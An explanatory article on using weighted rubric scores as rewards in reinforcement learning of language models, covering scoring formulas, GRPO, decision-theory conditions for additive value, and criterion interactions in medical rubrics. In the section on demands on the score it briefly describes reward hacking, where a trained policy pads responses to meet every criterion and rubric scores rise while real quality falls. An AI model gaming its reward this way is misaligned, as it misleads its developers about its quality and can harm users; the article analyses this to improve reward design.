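# Weighted Rubric Scores as Training Rewards for Language Models: When a Sum of Criteria Represents What Evaluators Value

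## What a weighted rubric is and how it becomes a training reward

A weighted rubric is a list of statements about a piece of work, each worth a set number of points. A grader checks which statements are true of the work and adds up their points. According to the survey *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), the method comes from education, where it is called analytic scoring. The alternative is holistic scoring, in which the grader gives the whole work a single mark. This leaves more room for one strong impression to affect how the grader judges everything else.

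Since 2025, developers of language models have widely used rubric scores in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model produces responses, each response receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can supply the reward by comparing an answer with the known solution or by running the code. Medical advice and legal analysis can't be checked this way. A rubric splits the question of how good a response is into smaller questions that a second language model can answer, and a weighted sum combines the answers into one number that serves as the reward. That number may not represent what the rubric's writer values, and even if it does at first, it may stop doing so after a model has been trained for weeks to raise it.

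### Criteria and verdicts

Take an invented case. A user tells a chat assistant that his chest has felt tight for an hour, and a physician writes four criteria for the response:

- A: urges an emergency call (10 points)
- B: explains possible causes (5 points)
- C: lists questions for a doctor (4 points)
- D: suggests lifestyle changes (3 points)

Each criterion's points are its weight, and the weights total 22. A response that meets only A scores 10/22, or about 0.45. A response that never mentions an emergency call but meets B, C and D scores 12/22, or about 0.55. An hour of chest tightness can mean a heart attack, so the physician would much rather the user received the first response.

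Real rubrics are longer, and their writers usually make a new one for every prompt. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 test conversations about health that OpenAI released in 2025, has 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives HealthBench's median as 11 criteria per conversation. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote rubrics of 10 to 30 criteria for 1,100 tasks in law and finance. Each criterion had to test exactly one thing, have a true-or-false answer that most readers would agree on, and contain everything a grader needed to know. No two criteria could overlap, because a sum counts every verdict separately and a response would otherwise lose points twice for one mistake.

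The grader in training is nearly always a language model, called the judge. In the HealthBench procedure, the judge reads the conversation, the response and a single criterion, then returns a brief explanation and a verdict of true or false. It repeats this for each criterion. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) instead had the judge score all criteria in one pass and let it award part of a criterion's weight. Judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, which is moderately. On 101 PRBench tasks, Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.605 between GPT-4.1 and the experts and 0.589 between two experts.

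### From verdicts to a number

Write *w* for the weight of a criterion and *z* for the verdict on it, with *z* = 1 if the response meets the criterion and *z* = 0 if it does not. The usual score is

$$R=\frac{\sum_{j} w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

The numerator is the sum of the points for every criterion the response meets. The denominator is the most points any response could earn, so a perfect response scores 1 however long the rubric is. Computing the score from separate verdicts in this way is called additive aggregation.

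Some criteria describe faults and carry negative weights. Meeting one of them lowers the numerator but not the denominator, so a score can fall below zero. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient who keeps bleeding into a joint while blood pressure drops. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician within the first two sentences to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The response mentioned fluids but gave no dose and did not say to call for help, so its total was −3 out of 25, or −0.12. An opening sentence telling the clinician to call for help would have raised the total by 20 points, because it would have earned 10 points and avoided the 10-point deduction.

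Many implementations then clip the score, so anything below 0 becomes 0. Ravichandran and colleagues clip the score of every response, whereas *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* and PRBench let single scores go negative and clip only the average over all conversations. This difference matters little for a published benchmark result, but in training, clipping each response erases the difference between a bad response and a much worse one, since both receive 0. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the problem by rewarding the absence of faults. A response earns the absolute value of a negative weight when it does *not* meet that criterion, and the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. Every score then lies between 0 and 1 without clipping. For any one rubric, this ranks responses exactly as the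 unclipped formula does, because it only adds a constant to the numerator and changes the denominator.

Partial scores are normal. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to write answers to 285 clinical cases, and other physicians found that the answers met an average of 10 of the 30 criteria for each case. The best of the 20 models in PRBench earned about half of the available points. With scores in this range, it matters a great deal which criteria a response missed, but the sum does not record that. Zheng and colleagues describe HealthBench's scoring as compensatory because points from one criterion make up for points lost on another.

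A judge can also score a response without adding up weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which gave this kind of training its usual vocabulary, calls the weighted sum explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the response together with the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10, which is holistic scoring with the rubric in view. Such a judge can give a 2 to the chest-tightness response that leaves out the emergency call, however many other criteria it meets. But nobody can see how the judge weighed the criteria, or check that it weighed them the same way twice. Gunjal and colleagues also tested a judge that saw no rubric, and they got their best overall results from implicit aggregation.

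### Where the weights come from

*Rubrics as Rewards* uses rubrics that GPT-4o wrote for about 20,000 medical prompts and o3-mini wrote for about 20,000 scientific ones, each from a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues told the models to write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and give each a label and a number: 5 for Essential, 3 or 4 for Important, 1 or 2 for Optional, and −1 or −2 for Pitfall, a common mistake. For explicit aggregation, they replaced these numbers with a fixed value for each label, chosen by hand: Essential 1.0, Important 0.7, Optional 0.3, and Pitfall 0.9. The Pitfall value is positive because the criterion describes avoiding the mistake.

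That last convention is easy to break. In one published rubric, a pitfall describes a fault ("Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection"). In another, a pitfall describes avoiding a fault (the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something about solubility). Both have a weight of −1, so a signed sum would subtract a point from a response that correctly avoids the solubility assumption.

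The label values also imply how much meeting some criteria can make up for missing others. One published medical rubric, on how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood, has two Essential criteria, three Important, one Optional and one Pitfall, with weights totaling 5.3. Recommending the safe dose is Essential, but a response that omits it and meets every other criterion still scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. Yet under the instructions given to the model that writes the rubrics, a medical response that misses an Essential criterion is invalid.

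Human experts assign weights using similar definitions. In HealthBench, physicians give each criterion between −10 and 10 points. PRBench uses the same scale but has its experts choose one of six severity levels before picking a number. "Critically Important" (8 to 10 points) is for criteria a response must meet to address the prompt, "Important" (4 to 7) is for those that strengthen a response but aren't required, and "Slightly Important" (1 to 3) is for optional extras. Three matching levels cover faults. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, gives its annotators nearly the same definitions on a scale from −3 to 3. On both scales, experts reserve the highest weight for necessary criteria, but the scoring lets two or three lesser criteria outweigh a necessary one.

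Other instructions leave more to judgment. *PanCanBench* (2026), on pancreatic cancer, had its rubric writers allot up to 10 points by "clinical and informational importance". In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), the weights reflect clinical importance and the harm an error could do. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) deliberately sets large penalties. A response loses 6 points for one fabricated citation, more than the 5 it gets for correctly identifying both the direction and the size of a treatment's effect. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians weighted their criteria "without a transparent rationale" for ranking one above another. *GAPS* is promoting a competing benchmark, which derives rubrics from clinical guidelines, but its objection applies to most of the field. Independent experts accepted 93.9% of PRBench's criteria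 as valid, but an expert can accept a criterion and still think that 9 points is far too many for it.

Language models now set weights during training as well. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), a model compares pairs of responses as training proceeds, writes new criteria for differences that the human-written rubric does not cover, and gives each an integer weight relative to the existing criteria. Bhattarai and colleagues asked a model to weight each criterion by its contribution to overall quality. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), some developers learn weights from people's preferences between responses or derive them from correlations among the criteria. Many developers weight all criteria equally.

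### From score to training update

Most of these projects train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in the DeepSeekMath paper. The model being trained is called the policy. One step of GRPO goes as follows.

1. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt. Gunjal and colleagues used 16, Bhattarai and colleagues 32. The policy sees only the prompt, never the rubric.
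2. The judge scores each response, which gives rewards *R*₁ to *R*ₙ.
3. The procedure subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_n)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_n)}$$

4. The procedure makes every word of a response with a positive advantage more likely and every word of one with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A cap limits how much a single step can change the policy, and many versions add a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

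Suppose the policy writes four responses to the user with chest tightness.

| Criteria met | Points | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.45 | −0.48 |
| B, C, D | 12 | 0.55 | +0.29 |
| B, D | 8 | 0.36 | −1.26 |
| A, B | 15 | 0.68 | +1.45 |

The update makes the response that only says to call an ambulance less likely, and the response that omits the ambulance more likely. The fourth response also says to call an ambulance, and reinforcing it makes that advice more likely, so the net effect on the advice depends on the other responses in the group.

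Adding the same constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages. The denominator of the rubric formula therefore has no effect on them, and neither does the choice between penalizing a fault and rewarding its absence, but clipping can change them.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes part of the information in the weights. If eight responses are identical except that four suggest lifestyle changes and four do not, the advantages are +1 and −1. If the responses differ only in whether they urge an emergency call, the advantages are again +1 and −1, although the rubric makes that criterion worth more than three times as much. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes leaving out the division because it biases training towards some prompts over others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)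 notes that prompts on which nearly every response fails and a few succeed then count for less, although the model may learn the most from them.

### Three demands on the score

A rubric score should at least be higher for the better of two responses. The chest-tightness rubric fails this test, but new weights would fix it. If criterion A were worth 13 points, the response with only the emergency call would score 13/25, and the one that meets every other criterion would score 12/25.

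GRPO uses each score's distance from the mean, so the scores must reflect how much better one response is than another, as well as rank them correctly. The repaired rubric still gets these differences wrong. The response that sends the user to hospital scores only one point more than the response that does not. The response that meets B, C and D scores four points more than the one that meets only B and D, although both leave the user at home. Training on these scores would therefore favor a list of questions four times as strongly as sending the user to hospital.

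Finally, the order of the scores and the distances between them must keep matching what evaluators value while the policy learns to maximise the score. People choose weights with familiar responses in mind, but training moves the policy towards any response that scores well. A response could list thirty possible causes, a page of questions and a diet plan, mention an ambulance only in the last line, and still meet all four criteria and score 22/22. Hardly any untrained model would write this, so a test on ordinary responses would not reveal the fault. Raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a case from medical training in which rubric scores rose while performance on criteria withheld from training fell below that of the untrained model.

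## The conditions under which a weighted sum can represent an evaluator's values

According to *ExecRubrics* (2026), a weighted rubric score assumes that criteria "contribute independently and linearly to the final score". In 1965 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn observed, in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, that most procedures for rating people or products on several criteria assume this independence, often without stating it.

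A fairly weak form of independence is enough if the score only has to rank responses. Training requires stronger forms because it also uses the distances between scores and compares policies that produce good and bad responses with different probabilities.

### Ranking responses

Suppose an evaluator can compare any two responses, and the comparisons are consistent in the sense that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. A value function gives each response a number, with higher numbers for better responses. It is additive if the number is a sum of separate contributions, one from each criterion:

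$$v(x_1,\dots,x_n)=v_1(x_1)+\dots+v_n(x_n)$$

Here *x*₁ is the level the response reaches on the first criterion, and so on. The rubric score is the special case in which each criterion has two levels and contributes either its weight or zero.

If value is additive, the criteria that two responses meet equally do not affect which is better. Suppose two responses to the user with chest tightness both urge an emergency call, but one also explains possible causes and the other lists questions for a doctor. Urging the call adds the same amount to both, so the evaluator must rank them in the same order as if both had left it out. This property is called preferential independence, and it means that preferences over some criteria do not depend on the fixed levels of the others. Criteria are mutually preferentially independent if the property holds for every subset of them.

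An evaluator with an additive value function always satisfies mutual preferential independence. The economist Gerard Debreu proved a partial converse in 1960, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*. If at least three criteria matter to the evaluator, and each criterion and the evaluator's preferences vary continuously, then mutual preferential independence guarantees an additive value function. The evaluator's ranking determines this function except for its zero point and unit, so the ranking alone fixes the relative importance of the criteria.

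The result relies on using one criterion as a yardstick for another. Suppose a response gets slightly better at explaining causes. The improvement in its list of questions that the evaluator considers exactly as good is one unit. From that new level of the list, the next improvement that matches the same step in the explanation is the second unit, and repeating this produces a scale for the list of questions. Independence ensures that the scale stays the same whatever the response does on other criteria, and a third criterion ensures that scales made with different yardsticks agree. With only two criteria, independence isn't enough, and the theorem also needs an assumption called the Thomsen condition.

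The method works only if an exact match exists at every step. In 1971, David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky replaced Debreu's continuity condition with a direct statement of this requirement, called solvability. Under solvability, if one level of a criterion makes a response better than some rival and another level makes it worse, a level in between makes the two equally good. Wakker argued in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (1988) that this version is preferable to Debreu's.

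Yes-or-no criteria violate both versions. A response either lists questions for a doctor or it doesn't, so there is no intermediate level that would exactly make up for a missing explanation. As Gonzales objected, the standard theorems require solvability on every component, which rules out applications with discrete variables. But according to *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not*, the classical results still hold with only three solvable components if independence holds, or two if a stronger condition holds. A rubric could therefore qualify if its judge gave finely graded partial credit on three criteria and yes-or-no verdicts on the rest. HealthBench and PRBench don't qualify, because all their verdicts are true or false.

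Even when criteria allow a few levels of partial credit, independence doesn't guarantee that a weighted sum can represent an evaluator's ranking. *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures* (Slinko, 2007) reproduces an example of Fishburn's with two criteria that have three levels each, such as "missed", "partly met" and "fully met". The nine combinations can be ranked so that a higher level is always better and independence holds throughout, but no assignment of numbers to the levels gives sums that produce this ranking.

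### Yes-or-no criteria

A yes-or-no rubric describes each response by the set of criteria it meets. Four criteria give 16 possible sets, and a weighted sum can represent the evaluator's values if some choice of weights ranks those sets in the evaluator's order.

Mathematicians first met this problem in probability theory. Bruno de Finetti asked when a person's judgments about which of two events is more likely can all come from numerical probabilities. An event is a set of possible states of the world, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those states, just as a rubric score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met. De Finetti's axiom is that adding the same new states to both events never changes which is more likely. For a rubric, this means that if two responses both meet the same additional criterion, the better response stays the better one, which is preferential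 independence for yes-or-no criteria.

De Finetti conjectured that his axiom was sufficient. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg disproved this in 1959 with a five-state example, as *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) recounts. According to *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011), they also found that the axiom is sufficient for up to four states.

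Slinko gives a ranking of this kind for the 32 sets that five items can form. Call the items criteria 1 to 5. The ranking obeys the axiom everywhere, and meeting more criteria is always better. It includes these four comparisons:

| Worse response meets | Better response meets | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 4 | w₁ + w₃ < w₄ |
| 1, 4 | 2, 3 | w₁ + w₄ < w₂ + w₃ |
| 3, 4 | 1, 5 | w₃ + w₄ < w₁ + w₅ |
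| 2, 5 | 1, 3, 4 | w₂ + w₅ < w₁ + w₃ + w₄ |

Each line is reasonable on its own, but no weights can produce the ranking. Adding the four inequalities gives 2w₁ + w₂ + 2w₃ + 2w₄ + w₅ on both sides, so this number would have to be smaller than itself.

Suitable weights fail to exist only when some list of comparisons contains each criterion as often on the worse side as on the better side. This is a theorem of Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg, which *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (2011) restates. Conder and Slinko, in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, call the requirements that rule out such lists cancellation conditions. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) also credits these conditions to Dana Scott's 1964 work.

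Checking these conditions is laborious. If no weights fit a ranking of the sets formed by *n* criteria, the ranking contains a contradictory list of at most *n* + 1 different comparisons, but the shortest such list may be almost that long. Slinko reports a result for 7 to 13 criteria, which covers HealthBench's median of 11. With 11 criteria, some rankings fit no weights, but every contradictory list they contain has at least 11 different comparisons.

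With five criteria, this should not worry rubric writers much. Weights of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10 give a tie in each of the four comparisons above and put no pair of sets in the wrong order. Every five-criterion ranking that obeys the axiom has weights that may produce ties but never reverse a pair. With six criteria, however, Conder and Slinko used a computer to find 5,202 rankings for which any choice of weights puts at least one pair of sets in the wrong order. But a physician would need firm opinions about many close calls to hold such a ranking, and nobody will rank the more than a billion sets that a 30-criterion rubric allows. Violations of independence are a more practical concern, since a single well-chosen question can reveal one.

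The theorems also assume that every combination of criteria is possible. This assumption fails when one criterion includes another. For example, a response can't give the correct dose of a drug without giving a dose. Peter Wakker showed that additive representation behaves differently when some combinations are missing, though theorists had often supposed otherwise. Independence among the remaining combinations is therefore weaker evidence that a sum represents the evaluator's values.

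### How much better one response is

With yes-or-no criteria, even a perfect ranking leaves the weights loose. In the repaired chest-tightness rubric, the emergency call is worth 13 points and the other criteria 5, 4 and 3. If the call were worth 100, all 16 sets would keep exactly the same order. GRPO removes the zero point and the unit from the scores in a group, but it doesn't remove a change like this one:

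| Criteria met | Advantage if the call is worth 13 | Advantage if the call is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Call, causes | +1.47 | +1.05 |
| Call only | +0.07 | +0.94 |
| Causes, questions, lifestyle | −0.21 | −0.96 |
| Causes, lifestyle | −1.33 | −1.04 |

When the call is worth 13 points, training barely reinforces the response that only sends the user to hospital, but at 100 points it reinforces that response almost as strongly as the best one. No ranking of responses can show which update is right. The evaluator also has to compare the differences between responses, for instance by judging whether the second response improves on the third by more than the first improves on the second.

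James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin built a theory on such judgments in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (1979). A measurable value function represents how strongly an evaluator prefers one option to another, as well as which one they prefer. For the function to be additive, the criteria must be difference independent, meaning that how much an improvement on one criterion is worth does not depend on the levels of the others.

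For yes-or-no criteria, the sum then follows without assuming continuity. If a response starts out meeting no criteria and then meets them one at a time, each criterion adds a gain, which by difference independence is the same whatever other criteria the response already meets. The value of the response is therefore its starting value plus the gains for the criteria it meets, and those gains are the weights. The risk lies in the earlier assumption that the evaluator's judgments about differences are consistent enough to be represented by numbers.

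Difference independence is stronger than preferential independence. Suppose each of three criteria doubles the value of a response, so that meeting none, one, two or three gives a value of 1, 2, 4 or 8. A sum with equal weights ranks all the responses correctly. But it adds the same amount for each criterion met, while the actual value rises by 1 for the first and 4 for the third.

Many people who build additive scores think they need only the weaker condition. Smith and Dyer (2022) present the disagreement as a dialogue. Smith asks whether mutual preferential independence is enough for an additive value function. Dyer agrees that it is, but adds that anyone who sets the scale for each attribute separately, without trading it off against another, is implicitly assuming measurable differences. Smith protests that people do this all the time without mentioning it. Physicians make much the same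 assumption when they give a criterion 7 points for importance without asking which other criteria would make up for its absence. Their 7 makes sense only as the size of an improvement, and only if that size stays the same from one response to the next.

The instructions in real rubrics often break this rule. For example, Gunjal and colleagues label some criteria Essential, meaning that a response that misses one is invalid. An optional detail can't improve an invalid response as much as it improves a valid one, so the label contradicts the weighted sum, which adds the same amount for the detail in both cases. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model* (2026) avoids the contradiction by recording a critical safety breach as a separate flag, which strong performance elsewhere cannot cancel.

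Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, describe two ways in which one criterion can depend on another. Credit for using evidence should shrink if the facts are wrong, and a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer should apply only if the response gives medical advice. They had a language model look for such dependencies in HealthBench's 5,000 rubrics, and it found at least one in 92% of them, with an average of about 11 per rubric. Two human annotators then checked 180 dependencies from HealthBench and two other benchmarks and accepted 91.7%. The figures are inexact because the annotators didn't look for dependencies the model had missed, and many of the accepted ones may be weak. Still, the figures suggest that difference independence fails somewhere in nearly every HealthBench rubric.

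### Policies as gambles

Training aims to raise a policy's average reward over the responses it might give to a prompt. In decision theory terms, a policy is a gamble whose prizes are responses.

Let *p*₁ be the probability that the policy's response meets the first criterion, *p*₂ the probability that it meets the second, and so on. If the score is a weighted sum and nothing clips it, the expected reward is

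$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,p_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

The formula depends on the probability of meeting each criterion, but not on which criteria the policy meets together. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that making a criterion one percentage point more likely to be met therefore always adds the same expected reward, in proportion to its weight, whatever the rest of the response is like. If a correct triage decision and a reminder to stay hydrated have equal weights, making either one a percentage point more likely adds the same expected reward, though the reminder is far easier to learn.

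An evaluator agrees with this way of scoring policies only if the criteria are additively independent, meaning that the evaluator's preferences between gambles depend only on each criterion's own probabilities, not on which criteria are met together. A utility function is a value function whose average ranks gambles as the evaluator does. Fishburn defined additive independence in a 1965 paper and proved that the utility function is a sum if the condition holds.

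The simplest test uses two equally weighted criteria, say 5 points each. One policy meets both criteria in half of its responses and neither in the other half. A second policy meets exactly one criterion in every response, and it meets each of the two equally often.

| Policy | Half of responses | Other half | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Exactly one | 5 | 5 | 5 |

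Suppose one policy meets both of two criteria in half of its responses and neither in the rest, while another meets exactly one in every response, each criterion half of the time. Any additive reward gives the two policies the same average, but an evaluator may prefer one of them, depending on the criteria. If the criteria are naming the right drug and giving the right dose, the first policy gives half its users a usable prescription and the second gives nobody a usable prescription, so a doctor would choose the first.

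Now suppose that one criterion rewards telling a user with a possible heart attack to call an ambulance, and the other rewards telling him to have someone drive him to an emergency department at once. Either instruction is enough to get him to hospital, so the exactly-one policy helps every user, while the both-or-neither policy gives half of its users neither instruction. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* treats such actions as interchangeable, and its graders give credit for any acceptable route to care without requiring a response to list them all.

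In symbols, write *u*(1,1) for the utility of meeting both criteria, *u*(1,0) for meeting only the first, and so on. Indifference between the two policies requires

$$u(1,1)+u(0,0)=u(1,0)+u(0,1)$$

Rearranging gives *u*(1,1) − *u*(0,1) = *u*(1,0) − *u*(0,0), so meeting the first criterion adds the same utility whether or not the response meets the second.

That resembles difference independence, but one condition can hold without the other because people may have attitudes to risk. A physician might think that each criterion adds a fixed amount of value to any response and still prefer a policy that always gives mediocre responses to one whose responses are equally likely to be excellent or useless. Researchers have long distinguished between functions built from choices between gambles and functions built from judgments of strength of preference. *Empirical and theoretical relationships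 between value and utility functions* (1984) compares the two and sets out to demonstrate that people's answers produce different ones. When a model has many users, though, a policy that is excellent half of the time is excellent for about half of the people. An evaluator who wants the greatest total value across all users will rank policies by their average value, and for that evaluator the two conditions coincide.

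GRPO treats the two policies in the test differently, although their expected rewards are equal. Suppose it samples eight responses from the both-or-neither policy, and four meet both criteria. Those four have advantages of +1 and the others have −1, so training pushes the policy towards meeting both. Eight responses from the exactly-one policy all score the same, so their advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) identifies the general problem as GRPO giving the same reward to different patterns of verdicts with the same total. The difference in treatment comes from the spread of the scores, so it would be the same whether the criteria were the drug and its dose or the two routes to hospital.

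### Testing the chest-tightness rubric

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* made tests of independence a normal part of decision analysis. An analyst doesn't ask whether two criteria are independent, because the word means too many things to too many people. The analyst describes concrete alternatives, changes something they have in common and watches whether the answer changes. For the chest-tightness rubric, the questions could be these:

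| Condition | Question to the physician |
|---|---|
| Preferential independence | Two responses leave out the emergency call. One explains causes and the other lists questions for a doctor. Which is better? Is your answer the same if both urge the call? |
| Difference independence | How much does explaining causes improve a response that leaves out the call? Does it improve a response that urges the call by just as much? |
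| Additive independence | One policy urges the call and explains causes in half of its responses, and does neither in the rest. Another always does exactly one, each equally often. Do you mind which we use? |

Suppose the physician values the emergency call alone at 100 and gives the other criteria these values:

| Criterion | Gain without the call | Gain with the call |
|---|---|---|
| Explains causes | 6 | 2 |
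| Lists questions | 1 | 3 |
| Suggests lifestyle changes | −4 | 1 |

The numbers are invented, but each has a reason. An explanation that chest tightness can mean a heart attack may lead the user to call an ambulance without being told to, so it matters most when the response omits that advice. A list of questions is more useful to someone who is about to see a doctor. Lifestyle advice on its own suggests a long-term problem and may keep the user at home, but after an emergency call it is harmless and might help later. Suppose also that the three lesser criteria don't affect one another. Each pair then gives the following results, with the gamble in the last column judged by its average value.

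| Pair | Can meeting one change whether the other helps? | Is the gain constant? | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call and causes | No | No | Exactly one (53 against 51) |
| Call and questions | No | No | Both or neither (51.5 against 50.5) |
| Call and lifestyle | Yes | No | Both or neither (50.5 against 48) |
| Causes and questions | No | Yes | Indifferent |
| Causes and lifestyle | No | Yes | Indifferent |
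| Questions and lifestyle | No | Yes | Indifferent |

The lifestyle criterion needs a negative weight in one kind of response and a positive weight in the other, so no single weight works for both. Meeting the criterion on causes or the one on questions always helps, but their order of importance changes. Without the call, the physician prefers causes to questions by 6 to 1, and with the call, the physician prefers questions to causes by 3 to 2. The weight for causes would therefore have to be both larger and smaller than the weight for questions. The analyst's first question compares two criteria with each other because asking only whether each one is always desirable would have missed this conflict.

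Published medical cases contain the same kind of dependency, even for emergency advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a 25-year-old with a stabbing pain on the left side of the chest that began that morning. A safe response asks about warning signs such as fainting or coughing blood and recommends emergency care if they are present. Sending everyone to the emergency room before asking counts as weak calibration, so the value of emergency advice depends on another criterion, whether the response first asks about warning signs. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) includes a case closer to the invented one, a 45-year-old man whose chest has felt tight for an hour and hurts more when he breathes deeply. The model told him to go to an emergency department immediately, and to call emergency services if he developed further symptoms such as fainting. Its answer scored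 5 out of 5 for clinical accuracy in the physician annotation, but a judge applying the criterion "urges an emergency call" literally might have failed it.

A weighted sum can still represent an evaluator's values for some of the responses. In the invented example, every failure of the sum involves the emergency call. Weights of 2, 3 and 1 for the other criteria reproduce the physician's values exactly among responses that urge the call, and weights of 6, 1 and −4 do so among responses that omit it. A rubric with one set of weights can't match the physician's values exactly in both groups.

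A compromise that is wrong by a few points is mostly harmless for ranking an ordinary mixture of responses, because the call is worth 100. But the mixture changes during training. Once the policy has learned to urge the call every time, all the responses in a group earn those 100 points and GRPO subtracts them out. The remaining differences in reward come entirely from the lesser criteria, and GRPO magnifies them by dividing by the standard deviation. If the rubric's writer had chosen weights of 6, 1 and −4 with the more dangerous responses in mind, training would now favor causes over questions and suppress lifestyle advice, the opposite of what the physician wants in both cases.

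## How criteria interact, and the formulas that can express it

Two criteria interact if the worth of meeting one depends on whether the response also meets the other. In the physician's invented values, the emergency call interacts with the other three criteria, each in a different way. The kind of interaction determines whether a sum gives too much or too little credit, and which formula could replace the sum.

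### Interactions in real rubrics

One criterion can be a prerequisite for another. Lv and colleagues gave the model that annotated their rubrics an example in which one criterion is explaining that a potassium level of 3.9 mmol/L is normal, and another is concluding that low potassium is probably not the main cause of the problem. A response that gets the fact wrong can reach the right conclusion only by luck, but it still earns full points for the conclusion when the scores are summed. Some prerequisites are weaker. Suggesting warm compresses makes more sense after identifying a likely muscle strain, but it may help even if the response doesn't identify the strain.

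In a joint requirement, each criterion has value only if the other is also met. A prescription, for example, needs both the right drug and the right dose. A sum with equal weights gives half the credit to a prescription that gets only one of them right, even though nobody can use it.

Substitutes, such as the two routes to hospital, produce the opposite error. One is enough, but a response that offers only one gets half the credit under a sum. Overlapping criteria are an extreme case because they describe nearly the same thing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* classifies 11.3% of the criteria in its medical training rubrics as duplicates. Lists also have diminishing returns. The second warning sign of a heart attack is worth more to the user than the tenth, but a sum gives them equal credit if each has its own criterion.

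A veto is a criterion that makes the rest of a response worthless if the response fails it, so it is in effect a prerequisite for every other criterion. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do banking work, has mandatory requirements of this kind.

Finally, a penalty may apply only in some contexts. Lv and colleagues give the example of a penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy, which applies only if the response meets the criterion "Mentions the patient is pregnant". Taken literally, this rule would not penalize a response that overlooks the pregnancy and recommends the drug. The condition should be a fact about the patient. Whoever writes the rubric for that prompt can then include the penalty or leave it out, so there is no interaction to express. An interaction arises when the condition concerns the response. For example, lifestyle advice deserves a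 penalty only if the response leaves out the emergency call.

The table gives an invented value for each combination of two criteria. A sum with 5 points for each criterion produces only the first row.

| Relation | Neither | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First is a prerequisite or veto | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Joint requirement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
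| Substitutes | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Diminishing returns | 0 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Second is harmful without the first | 0 | 10 | −5 | 10 |

### Priority without interaction

Some ranking errors that seem to come from interactions between criteria are caused only by the weights. For example, raising the weight of the call from 10 points to 13 corrected the wrong ranking in the original chest-tightness rubric. With yes-or-no verdicts, a criterion worth more than all the others combined has strict priority, so every response that meets it outscores every response that doesn't.

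Giving one criterion strict priority in a long rubric requires very unequal weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a training rubric for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points in total, and listing urgent warning signs is worth 10 points. That criterion would need 224 points to outweigh the other 31 combined. To rank all the criteria this way, so that each outweighs all those below it combined, the weights must roughly double at each step. With 11 criteria, the top weight would be about a thousand times the bottom one.

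Partial credit makes this even harder. If the judge scores the emergency call in tenths, one tenth of its weight has to exceed the 12 points for everything else, so the call must be worth more than 120 points. If the judge can give any fraction, no weight is large enough.

Lifestyle advice helps when the call is present but harms when it is absent. This is a real interaction, and raising the weight of the call does not resolve the conflict over the advice.

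### Gates and products

The simplest formula for a veto multiplies the weighted sum by a gate:

$$R=G\,\frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *G* is 1 if the response meets every mandatory criterion and 0 otherwise. *Bank-World* uses this formula. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the score by the verdict on each of its rules against reward hacking, so a response that breaks any rule scores 0. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the answer and for all the positive criteria.

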